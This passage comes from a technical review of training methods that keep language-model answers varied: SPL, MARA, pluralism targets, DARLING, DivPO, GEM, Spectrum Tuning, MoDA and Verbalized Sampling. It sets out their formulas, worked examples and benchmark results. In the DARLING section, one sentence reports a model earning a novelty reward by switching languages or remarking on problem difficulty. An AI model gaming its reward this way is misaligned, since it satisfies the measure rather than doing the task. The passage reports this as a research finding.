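$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(a\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right).$$

With a larger $a$, a smaller gap between the answers makes the loss small. But if a pair has only one judgement, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, as in DPO. The proof of proportional shares assumes that the data show how a whole population is divided.

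In the chat experiments, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on Anthropic's preference data with $\beta=0.1$ and eight values of $a/\beta$ between 1 and 11. They sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and scored the answers on three measures of diversity (embedding distance, logical disagreement and varied content) and three of quality. SPL offered a better trade-off than DPO with a raised token-level temperature in all nine pairings of a diversity measure with a quality measure. In six of the nine, it also beat DPO combined with top-p, top-k or min-p sampling, which exclude unlikely tokens so that a high temperature harms quality less.

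Higher settings reduced quality. SPL's answers never became mostly nonsensical, even at a ratio of 11, whereas DPO's did at temperatures above about 1.5. One SPL sample at a ratio of only 2, though, includes a garbled quotation attributed to Frantz Fanon. Slocum and colleagues found that SPL worked best at settings between ordinary DPO and proportional representation, perhaps because of errors in the labels.

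This compromise gives up most of the promised representation. With $\beta=0.1$, proportional shares require a ratio of 10. At a ratio of 2, an 80/20 split still becomes about a thousand to one, and at 4 it becomes 97/3. In the political test, the models answered 60 statements from the Political Compass questionnaire 32 times each, and a judge rated each answer's agreement with the statement from 1 to 4. SPL at a ratio of 2 produced more varied stances than DPO. Raising DPO's temperature to 1.4 produced about as much variety as SPL, but the answers were less coherent. The test didn't compare the models' stances with the views of any group of people, so it doesn't show how well SPL represents a population.

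To test repeated sampling, Slocum and colleagues trained an SFT version of Mistral-7B on a broader preference dataset, then drew 128 attempts at each mathematics problem. The table shows the percentage of problems solved at least once.

| Method | GSM8K hard, 1 attempt | GSM8K hard, 128 attempts | MATH hard, 128 attempts | GSM8K medium, 128 attempts | MATH medium, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
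| DPO | 1.4 | 48.8 | 28.0 | 85.3 | 69.1 |
| DPO, temperature 1.1 | 1.2 | 54.1 | 30.6 | 80.2 | 62.7 |
| SPL, ratio 1.1 | 1.2 | 58.3 | 29.2 | 81.1 | 62.0 |
| SPL, ratio 1.2 | 0.9 | 43.1 | 31.9 | 74.4 | 67.0 |

SPL did better than plain DPO on the hardest problems but worse on medium-difficulty ones, and the best ratio differed between GSM8K and MATH. On hard GSM8K problems, SPL with a ratio of 1.1 needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128, but with a ratio of 1.2 it did worse than DPO. When both methods used min-p sampling, DPO did best on hard GSM8K problems and SPL did best on hard MATH problems. Unlike temperature, which users can change after training, each ratio requires training a separate model.

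The calibration tests used the probabilities of the letters A to D on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and TruthfulQA. DPO made calibration worse than in the SFT model. Higher ratios reduced the calibration error until it was below the SFT model's, with accuracy similar to DPO's. Because the rest of the training was the same, this is good evidence that the weight on entropy affects calibration. But it isn't evidence that SPL is better than ordinary temperature scaling, which does nearly the same thing when the answer is one letter. Slocum and colleagues note that token-level temperature works well on multiple-choice questions.

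### Equal shares for every good answer

Neither preference matching nor SPL deals fully with ties. If all correct proofs earn the same reward, SPL still favours the ones that the reference model favours, though less strongly. GX-Chen and colleagues designed Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA) to make every good answer equally likely. For each prompt, it adds a few steps to ordinary reinforcement learning:

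1. Sample several answers and score them.
2. Count an answer as good if its reward reaches a threshold. For verifiable rewards this can be a fixed number, and for a reward model it can be an upper percentile of the sampled scores.
3. Choose as the anchor $z$ the good answer that the reference model considers most likely.
4. Replace the reward of every good answer $y$ with

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

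The rest of the answers keep their rewards, and training continues as usual with the KL penalty. The rarer a good answer is under the reference model, the larger its bonus. In the optimal policy, the bonus cancels the reference probability exactly:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\bar r(y)/\beta}=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}.$$

The right side doesn't depend on $y$, so all good answers get the same probability. In the earlier example, a reference model gives a common proof 9% of the time and a rare one 1% of the time. At $\beta=0.1$, MARA raises the rare proof's reward from 1 to $1+0.1\ln 9\approx1.22$, and the optimal split between the two becomes 50/50 instead of 90/10.

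The method also erases differences in quality above the threshold. In the example where a common answer has a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one has a reward of 1.0, suppose the threshold is 0.7. The common answer is the anchor, so at $\beta=0.1$ the rarer answer's reward falls from 1.0 to 0.94. The rarer answer then gets half the probability, instead of the 65% it would have had without MARA.

MARA worked well when a model had to produce a 1 or a 2. For a more realistic test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained the chat model Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 conversations from real users, with a reward model scoring its answers. They used RLOO, which compares each answer's score with the average score of the others sampled for the same prompt. The table is based on ten answers to each creative prompt. Answers count as distinct only if they differ in kind, not just in wording. A larger, separate reward model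 measured quality.

| Model | Quality | Distinct n-grams | Embedding distance | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Quality, n-gram variety and the number of distinct answers were all higher than with RLOO, but embedding distance was not, and it stayed below its level before training. The number of distinct answers has a standard error of about 0.25, so the reverse-KL version's gain of 0.26 could easily be chance. The forward-KL version's gain of 0.74 is more convincing, but the proof of equal shares covers only reverse KL.

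The two measures of content can disagree, because a model may add a few new kinds of answer while its answers stay close together on average. MARA also does not distinguish new ideas from new phrasings. It equalizes the probabilities of texts, so, like an entropy bonus, it favours ideas with many acceptable wordings. Its formula should therefore lead to more varied phrasing.

A test on drug design had a similar result. GX-Chen and colleagues applied MARA to a model that proposes molecules, with a budget of 10,000 reward calculations. On one task, the average number of different high-reward molecules rose from 6,569 to 6,834, but the number of broadly different structures fell from 67 to 59. On another, the number of molecules rose from 5,433 to 5,635, and the number of broadly different structures barely changed.

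MARA also depends on which answers the model samples. The chat experiment drew five answers per prompt. If only one passes the threshold, it is its own anchor and its reward doesn't change, so MARA can't raise the reward of a good answer unless a more common good answer is sampled with it.

### A chosen distribution of viewpoints

Dierking and colleagues regulate viewpoints instead of texts. For prompts on which they want several views represented, a developer specifies a pluralism target $q(m)$, the share of answers that should express each viewpoint $m$. If $p_\pi(m)$ is the policy's total probability for all answers expressing that viewpoint, the objective is

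$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\gamma D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\pi\,\|\,q),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the new penalty. With equal target shares, the penalty is the same as an entropy bonus over meanings. The advantage of the more general form is that the shares can be unequal.

Two theorems describe the optimum. The first says that the target changes how often each viewpoint appears but not how the policy expresses it. If $\pi^*$ is the ordinary optimal policy and $p^*$ its viewpoint distribution, the new policy $\pi_q$ multiplies all answers expressing viewpoint $m$ by the same factor:

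$$\pi_q(y)=\pi^*(y)\,\frac{p_q(m)}{p^*(m)}.$$

If 70% of the pro-tram answers under ordinary training argue from air quality and 30% from cost, that 70/30 split stays the same. According to the second theorem, the new viewpoint shares $p_q$ are a compromise between the ordinary shares and the target:

$$p_q(m)\;\propto\;p^*(m)^{\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}\,q(m)^{\gamma/(\beta+\gamma)}.$$

Dierking and colleagues state the theorems for a fixed limit on the divergence from the target. Any limit above zero that forces a change corresponds to some value of $\gamma$, and a limit of zero makes the shares match the target exactly.

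Suppose labellers favour the tram line by 80 to 20, the reference model is even, $\beta=0.1$ and the developer wants 50/50. Without the new penalty, the odds are a million to one in favour of the tram line. With it, the split is 99.9/0.1 at $\gamma=0.1$, 78/22 at $\gamma=1$ and 53/47 at $\gamma=10$. Matching 50/50 would lower the regularized reward by 0.62. With $\gamma$ fixed at 1, the minority view's share would stay at or above 20% however small $\beta$ became. Dierking and colleagues prove more generally that a viewpoint with a positive target share never disappears just because the pressure from the reward increases, although a large reward gap can still make it very rare.

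In practice, nobody can calculate $p_\pi$ exactly, so they estimate it with stance-distribution matching (SDM). One language model decides which prompts involve a given value, such as individualism. The policy writes eight answers to each prompt, and a language model judge places the answers to relevant prompts on a scale from 1 to 7 between the value's two poles. A running count, covering roughly the last 256 rated answers, estimates the current distribution $\hat p$. Each answer with stance $s$ then earns an extra reward of

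$$\gamma\,\big[\ln q(s)-\ln\hat p(s)\big].$$

If the target for a stance is 25% but it makes up 50% of recent answers, each further answer with that stance loses $0.69\gamma$. If it makes up 5%, each one gains $1.61\gamma$. Incoherent or irrelevant answers get a fixed penalty, which prevents the policy from avoiding the target by writing nonsense.

The preliminary test consisted of two runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using open-ended versions of the everyday questions from CDEval. Each run rewarded one side of one value and set a target mix of answers for another. In one run, the reward favoured indulgence over restraint, while the target divided answers evenly between individualism and collectivism. In both runs, the model moved strongly towards the rewarded side, and its stances on the other value moved closer to the target. Maximizing a reward on one subject therefore doesn't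 rule out keeping a mixture of answers on another. However, the same kind of judge supplied the training signal and measured success, and Dierking and colleagues leave open whether SDM preserves steerability.

SDM also departs from the theorems by pooling stances across all the prompts that involve a value, so a policy can meet a 50/50 target by always taking the individualist side on one question and the collectivist side on another. Dierking and colleagues consider pooling the more natural aim because it doesn't require a model to change its stance each time someone repeats a request. But everyone who asked about the tram line could then hear the same side. The targets in the test also gave no weight to a stance of 4, the balanced middle, so training discouraged answers that presented both sides equally.

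### One question under all four objectives

The methods' results differ most clearly when labellers and the reference model favour different answers. Suppose 80% of labellers prefer answer B to answer A, the reference model gives A 90% of the time, and $\beta=0.1$. The table assumes that both answers pass the thresholds for preference matching and MARA, and that training toward the developer's target of 60% A and 40% B reaches it exactly.

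| Objective | What determines the shares | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary KL penalty | labellers' preferences, greatly amplified, and the reference model | 99.999% |
| Preference matching | labellers' preferences | 80% |
| SPL, $a=0.2$ | labellers' preferences, amplified, and the reference model, weakened | 99.7% |
| SPL, $a=1$ | labellers' preferences and a slight pull from the reference model | 76% |
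| MARA | equal shares for all good answers | 50% |
| Pluralism target | the developer's choice | 40% |

Each of these results is defensible if A and B are positions on the tram line. If A is a fact and B is a popular misconception, all of them are wrong, because the model should nearly always answer A. MARA could avoid the mistake if its threshold came from a reliable check of correctness, since B would then not count as a good answer. The other three have no such check. Xiao and colleagues say a policy needs to match preferences only on questions without a single correct answer, but their objective doesn't identify those questions. SDM selects prompts by whether they involve the chosen value, not by whether they have a correct answer.

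## Diversity rewards, data and sampling methods

Developers can also widen a model's range of answers without changing the regularizer, by rewarding variety, choosing different preference pairs, changing the earlier fine-tuning, or changing how they prompt the finished model. Researchers have tested most of these methods only for variety. The main exceptions are Spectrum Tuning and a few prompting methods.

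### Rewarding difference

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* presents DARLING, a method that samples eight answers to each prompt and uses a trained classifier to group those with the same meaning. An answer's diversity score $d$ is the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. The answer's reward is $r\times d$, where $r$ is its usual quality score.

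Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming. Two use the same pun on "bug", one is a different joke and one is nonsense. The last two columns show each answer's reward relative to the group average, with and without the diversity score.

| Answer | Quality | Diversity | Product | Advantage, quality only | Advantage, DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pun on "bug" | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.60 | +0.30 | +0.14 |
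| Same pun, reworded | 0.8 | 2/3 | 0.53 | +0.20 | +0.08 |
| Different joke | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | +0.14 |
| Nonsense | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.50 | −0.36 |

Training on quality alone would not reinforce the different joke, but DARLING reinforces it as strongly as the best pun. This result depends on where zero falls on the quality scale, and Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero. If every quality score were 2 points higher, the products would be 1.93, 1.87, 2.60 and 2.10, and the nonsense would get a higher reward than the best pun.

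Even with a sensible scale, rewarding difference can favour unlikely answers. Suppose a model's answers have two possible meanings, with qualities $r_1$ and $r_2$, and it gives the first with probability $p$. Any other sample differs from the first meaning with probability $1-p$, so the average rewards are $r_1(1-p)$ and $r_2p$. Without a KL penalty, training settles where these are equal:

$$p=\frac{r_1}{r_1+r_2}.$$

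If a model sampled answers in proportion to their reward, two equally good opinions about a tram line would each appear half the time, regardless of how many people held them. But if a reward model gave a correct fact 1.0 and a plausible misconception 0.6, the model would assert the misconception 37.5% of the time. An uncommon mistake also gets the same diversity score as a neglected but reasonable view. An automatic correctness check avoids this problem by giving wrong answers zero reward, however unusual they are.

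The researchers trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real users. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval, a test of answer quality, and the number of answers with different meanings on NoveltyBench.

| Model | Win rate, 8B | Distinct answers, 8B | Win rate, 70B | Distinct answers, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9% | 5.28 | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 | 73.3% | 2.31 |
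| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 | 80.4% | 4.26 |

Before training, the 70B model recommended Amazon all four times when a user asked where to buy a leather wallet. After training, it named Bellroy twice and Fossil and Coach once each.

Part of DARLING's improvement in quality comes from omitting a step in which GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. Omitting this step from GRPO raised the 8B model's win rate to 52.6%, which leaves 2.6 points for the diversity reward. The number of distinct answers was still only 2.28, so the gain in variety is more clearly due to the diversity reward. However, the classifier that supplied the reward learned from the same human annotations as NoveltyBench's own classifier, so the benchmark partly measures what training rewarded.

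On competition mathematics, Qwen3-4B solved 26.9% of problems in one attempt when trained with DARLING, compared with 23.4% under GRPO. Within 128 attempts, it solved 61.0% with DARLING and 53.4% with GRPO. Rewarding unusual four-token sequences instead of unusual meanings lowered single-attempt accuracy to 22.5%. The model often earned that reward by switching languages or commenting on how hard the problem was.

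*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* rewards novelty one token at a time. A small network predicts how the language model's internal representation of the text will change after the next token, and the size of its error becomes a bonus. The bonus applies only when the language model chooses a token other than its most likely one. As the network learns, the bonus for familiar continuations shrinks.

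The tests used four Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, on summarization and general instructions. For Gemma-2B's summaries, the method recovered 37% of the n-gram variety that ordinary RLHF had lost relative to SFT, but only 18% of the variety measured by embeddings, with a slightly higher reward. In all eight combinations of model and task, the answers were still less varied than the SFT model's when measured by embeddings. Extending the bonus to every token lowered the reward on summaries from 0.95 to 0.88 without adding variety. The bonus for unpredictable text does not directly depend on whether an answer is plausible, so only the ordinary reward discourages strange answers.

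### Choosing different preference pairs

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep the DPO loss and change which answers it compares. For each prompt, their method, DivPO, works as follows:

1. Sample a pool of answers and score them with a reward model.
2. Put answers near the top of the pool's reward range in a "chosen" set and answers near the bottom in a "rejected" set. A threshold $\rho$ sets how much of the range each set covers.
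3. Measure how unusual each answer is, by its probability under the model, by how often its words occur in the set, or by asking another language model.
4. Take the most unusual answer from the chosen set as the winner and the least unusual from the rejected set as the loser.

Suppose a model gives two common answers, scoring 10 and 1, and two rare ones, scoring 9 and 0. Ordinary DPO on the best and worst answers would train the model to prefer the common 10 to the rare 0. With $\rho=20\%$, DivPO would train it to prefer the rare 9 to the common 1.

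In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated random personas, each with a first name, a city and an occupation. The original model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. On average across the three attributes, 24% of its values were distinct. Training on fresh samples changed that to 9% with DPO and 54% with DivPO. The reward model's scores barely changed. Every persona in the correct format earned the same reward, so the rejected responses in DivPO's training pairs were mostly acceptable personas with common attributes. Rejecting common answers makes sense for random names, but the most common acceptable answer to a factual question is often the best one.

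In a second test, the model listed five keywords for a story. With $\rho=30\%$, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's and scored 6.4% lower on quality. Raising the threshold increased variety and lowered quality. These measures count words, so they can't show whether full stories would have more varied plots. In the DARLING experiments, which grouped answers by meaning, the 8B model trained with DivPO gave 4.34 distinct answers, about twice as many as with GRPO, but its win rate was lower than GRPO's, at 43.5%.

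### Fine-tuning for a wide distribution

A KL penalty towards a narrow SFT model preserves little variety, so some researchers work on SFT itself. In *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out that the usual loss raises the probability of the example token and lowers that of all others, with no stopping point. Training on "I like coffee" therefore makes "tea" less likely, although it is just as sensible. Their method, GEM, takes probability mainly from the most likely alternatives and protects the less likely ones.

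With enough data, GEM's optimal model is the data distribution with each probability raised to a power (0.7 in the main experiments) and the results rescaled to sum to 1. A 90/10 split in the data becomes 82/18 in the model. Like an entropy bonus, this can make a calibrated model underconfident.

After training on general conversations, Llama-3.1-8B had an entropy of 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with the usual loss. Both methods gave single answers of practically the same quality in chat and programming, but GEM raised the share of programming problems solved within 100 attempts from 75.5% to 82.5%. GEM also caused less forgetting: scores on six general benchmarks fell by an average of 0.3 points, compared with 1.5 for the usual loss. The tests covered variety and ability, not calibration or viewpoints.

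Adding spread is sometimes the wrong correction. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that models can be either more or less varied than their target, and that fine-tuning can bring them closer to it in both cases.

Spectrum Tuning, from Sorensen and colleagues, supplies the target through its training data, which cover more than 90 tasks, including survey responses, poems in a given form and draws from random distributions. Each training sequence describes a task and then lists many valid outputs in random order, and the loss counts only the outputs. When the model predicts the first output, its only input is the description, so it does best by spreading probability over all the valid outputs in the right proportions. Predicting later outputs trains it to adjust to the examples already listed.

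The table averages results for Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B when the models are given only a description of each task. Divergence is the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the target distribution, which is mostly based on people's responses.

| Version | Distinct valid answers in 100 | Divergence from target |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.8 | 0.083 |
| Instruction-tuned | 11.7 | 0.228 |
| Spectrum Tuning from the base model | 36.7 | 0.069 |
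| Spectrum Tuning from the instruction-tuned model | 33.4 | 0.069 |

The base models did badly on the first measure because they often failed to follow the description. When the prompt also included three examples, the base models gave 44.2 distinct valid answers, compared with 49.2 after Spectrum Tuning.

Unlike the methods above, Spectrum Tuning was tested directly on both viewpoints and calibration. On questions from international opinion surveys, the Spectrum-tuned Gemma model had a divergence of 0.077 from people's answers, compared with 0.094 for the base model and 0.270 for the instruction-tuned one. In tests of predicting an individual's choices, Spectrum-tuned models had the lowest calibration error in 9 of 15 comparisons. This result doesn't establish that the models are calibrated about facts.

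The models were less capable assistants than the instruction-tuned versions. They scored lower on general benchmarks, about the same as base models, and often missed requirements such as answering in five words. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that producing the best single answer and producing a faithful distribution may require separate models.

### Giving one model several roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* (September 2026) trains one model to give either varied answers or a single ordinary one. During training, the prompt assigns the model one of six numbered roles without describing them. Each role answers the same question, and an answer earns a larger diversity bonus the farther its embedding is from that of the most similar answer by another role. To get the bonus, the answer must also reach a quality threshold set by the original model's answers to that prompt. Users can get a single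 ordinary answer by leaving out the role.

With reasoning turned off, the method, MoDA, raised Qwen3-8B's average embedding distance on four writing and research tasks from 0.16 to 0.42, compared with 0.27 for DivPO. The average score on seven general benchmarks rose from 62.9% to 73.2%. On the same distance measure, the trained model was 77% more diverse than the original model given the same roles, so the roles alone don't explain the variety. When the researchers rewarded only diversity, answers became even more varied but accuracy collapsed.

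The quality threshold didn't always keep quality from falling. With reasoning turned on, MoDA raised the embedding distance between answers on NoveltyBench from 0.26 to 0.80, while quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39. On another set of open-ended requests, the distance reached 0.91, so answers to the same request had almost unrelated embeddings, and some had probably strayed from the request.

One example in the paper shows how this can happen. Asked for a well-received book that often appears in top book lists, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times. The six roles named that book, *The Great Gatsby* and four others that all have "night" or "midnight" in the title. One of those four, the crime novel *The Night Fire*, is a doubtful answer. The paper's tests cover variety and general ability, but not calibration or the range of viewpoints.

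### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of the narrowing to labellers' preference for familiar text. They model the reward as

$$r(y)=r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)+b\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y),$$

where $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the answer's real quality and $b$ is the strength of the preference for familiarity. Among equally good answers, the optimal policy is then proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,1+b/\beta}$. Ties in quality are no longer ties in reward, so training favours whatever the reference model already favoured.

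To test this, they took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters found the more typical answer more helpful, and the fitted value of $b$ was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model used to measure typicality. With $b=0.57$ and $\beta=0.1$, the exponent is 6.7, and a 60/40 split becomes 94/6. But the fit used log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, the exponent is only about 1.06, and the 60/40 split becomes 61/39. The evidence for the bias is good, but it doesn't show that the bias causes most of the collapse.

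The proposed remedy requires no training. The user asks for five jokes with a probability for each, rather than one joke, and can ask for only unlikely ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that even a collapsed model's most typical response to this request is a varied set. They tested the method on GPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. In creative writing, it gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of direct requests and raised human ratings by 25.7%. It recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. They report no loss of factual accuracy or safety, although quality declined when they asked for too many answers at once.

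The probabilities may not be needed for variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with asking for all the answers in a list. On simple questions with many valid answers, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities with the plain request and 87.2% with probabilities. For an 8B Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

Other prompts vary how the model arrives at an answer. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) has the model write a random string and use it as a source of randomness. In the MoDA experiments, this raised Qwen3-8B's average embedding distance from 0.17 to 0.23 but lowered its instruction-following score from 79.7% to 61.9%. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) varies the language a model reasons in, and reports that this broadened the cultural knowledge and values in its answers.

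### What training leaves in the weights

The success of prompting seems to conflict with evidence that sampling can't undo the collapse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which, after alignment, 40–79% of TruthfulQA questions produced answers that all had the same meaning. Liu concluded that the collapse lies in the learned distribution, not in how answers are sampled from it.

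Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it chose A in all 200 attempts. On some such tasks, the log-probabilities of the top two options differed by more than 14. Restoring a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2. When asked to describe the distribution instead, the model answered 70/30, but this is weak evidence that it can describe distributions because the prompt had already stated those figures.

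Their test on 100 Pew survey questions is more informative because the prompt didn't contain the answer. When GPT-4o answered as 100 different people, 46% of the responses would have had to change to match the public's answers. When it estimated the public's answers directly, the figure was 22%. For simulations that need a separate response from each person, Jang and colleagues shuffled the options and reworded the questions, which reduced the error by 21%.

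These findings are compatible because they concern different prompts. After training, a model can have almost no chance of giving its second-best joke when asked to "tell me a joke", yet still include it when asked to "tell me five jokes". Prompting therefore shows that the weights retain information about alternatives, but not that the model would produce them at suitable rates. Any probabilities the model writes down are also part of its generated answer, so they need to be checked against data, as in the Pew test.

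Spectrum Tuning also reports that models matched the target distributions equally well whether their training started from instruction-tuned or base models. The test tasks came from different sources than the training data, so much of the information about how people answer must have survived instruction tuning. Some views may still have been lost. Zhang and colleagues recovered two-thirds of the base model's diversity, but that figure compares only amounts of variety, and the recovered answers may not be the ones that training had made rare.
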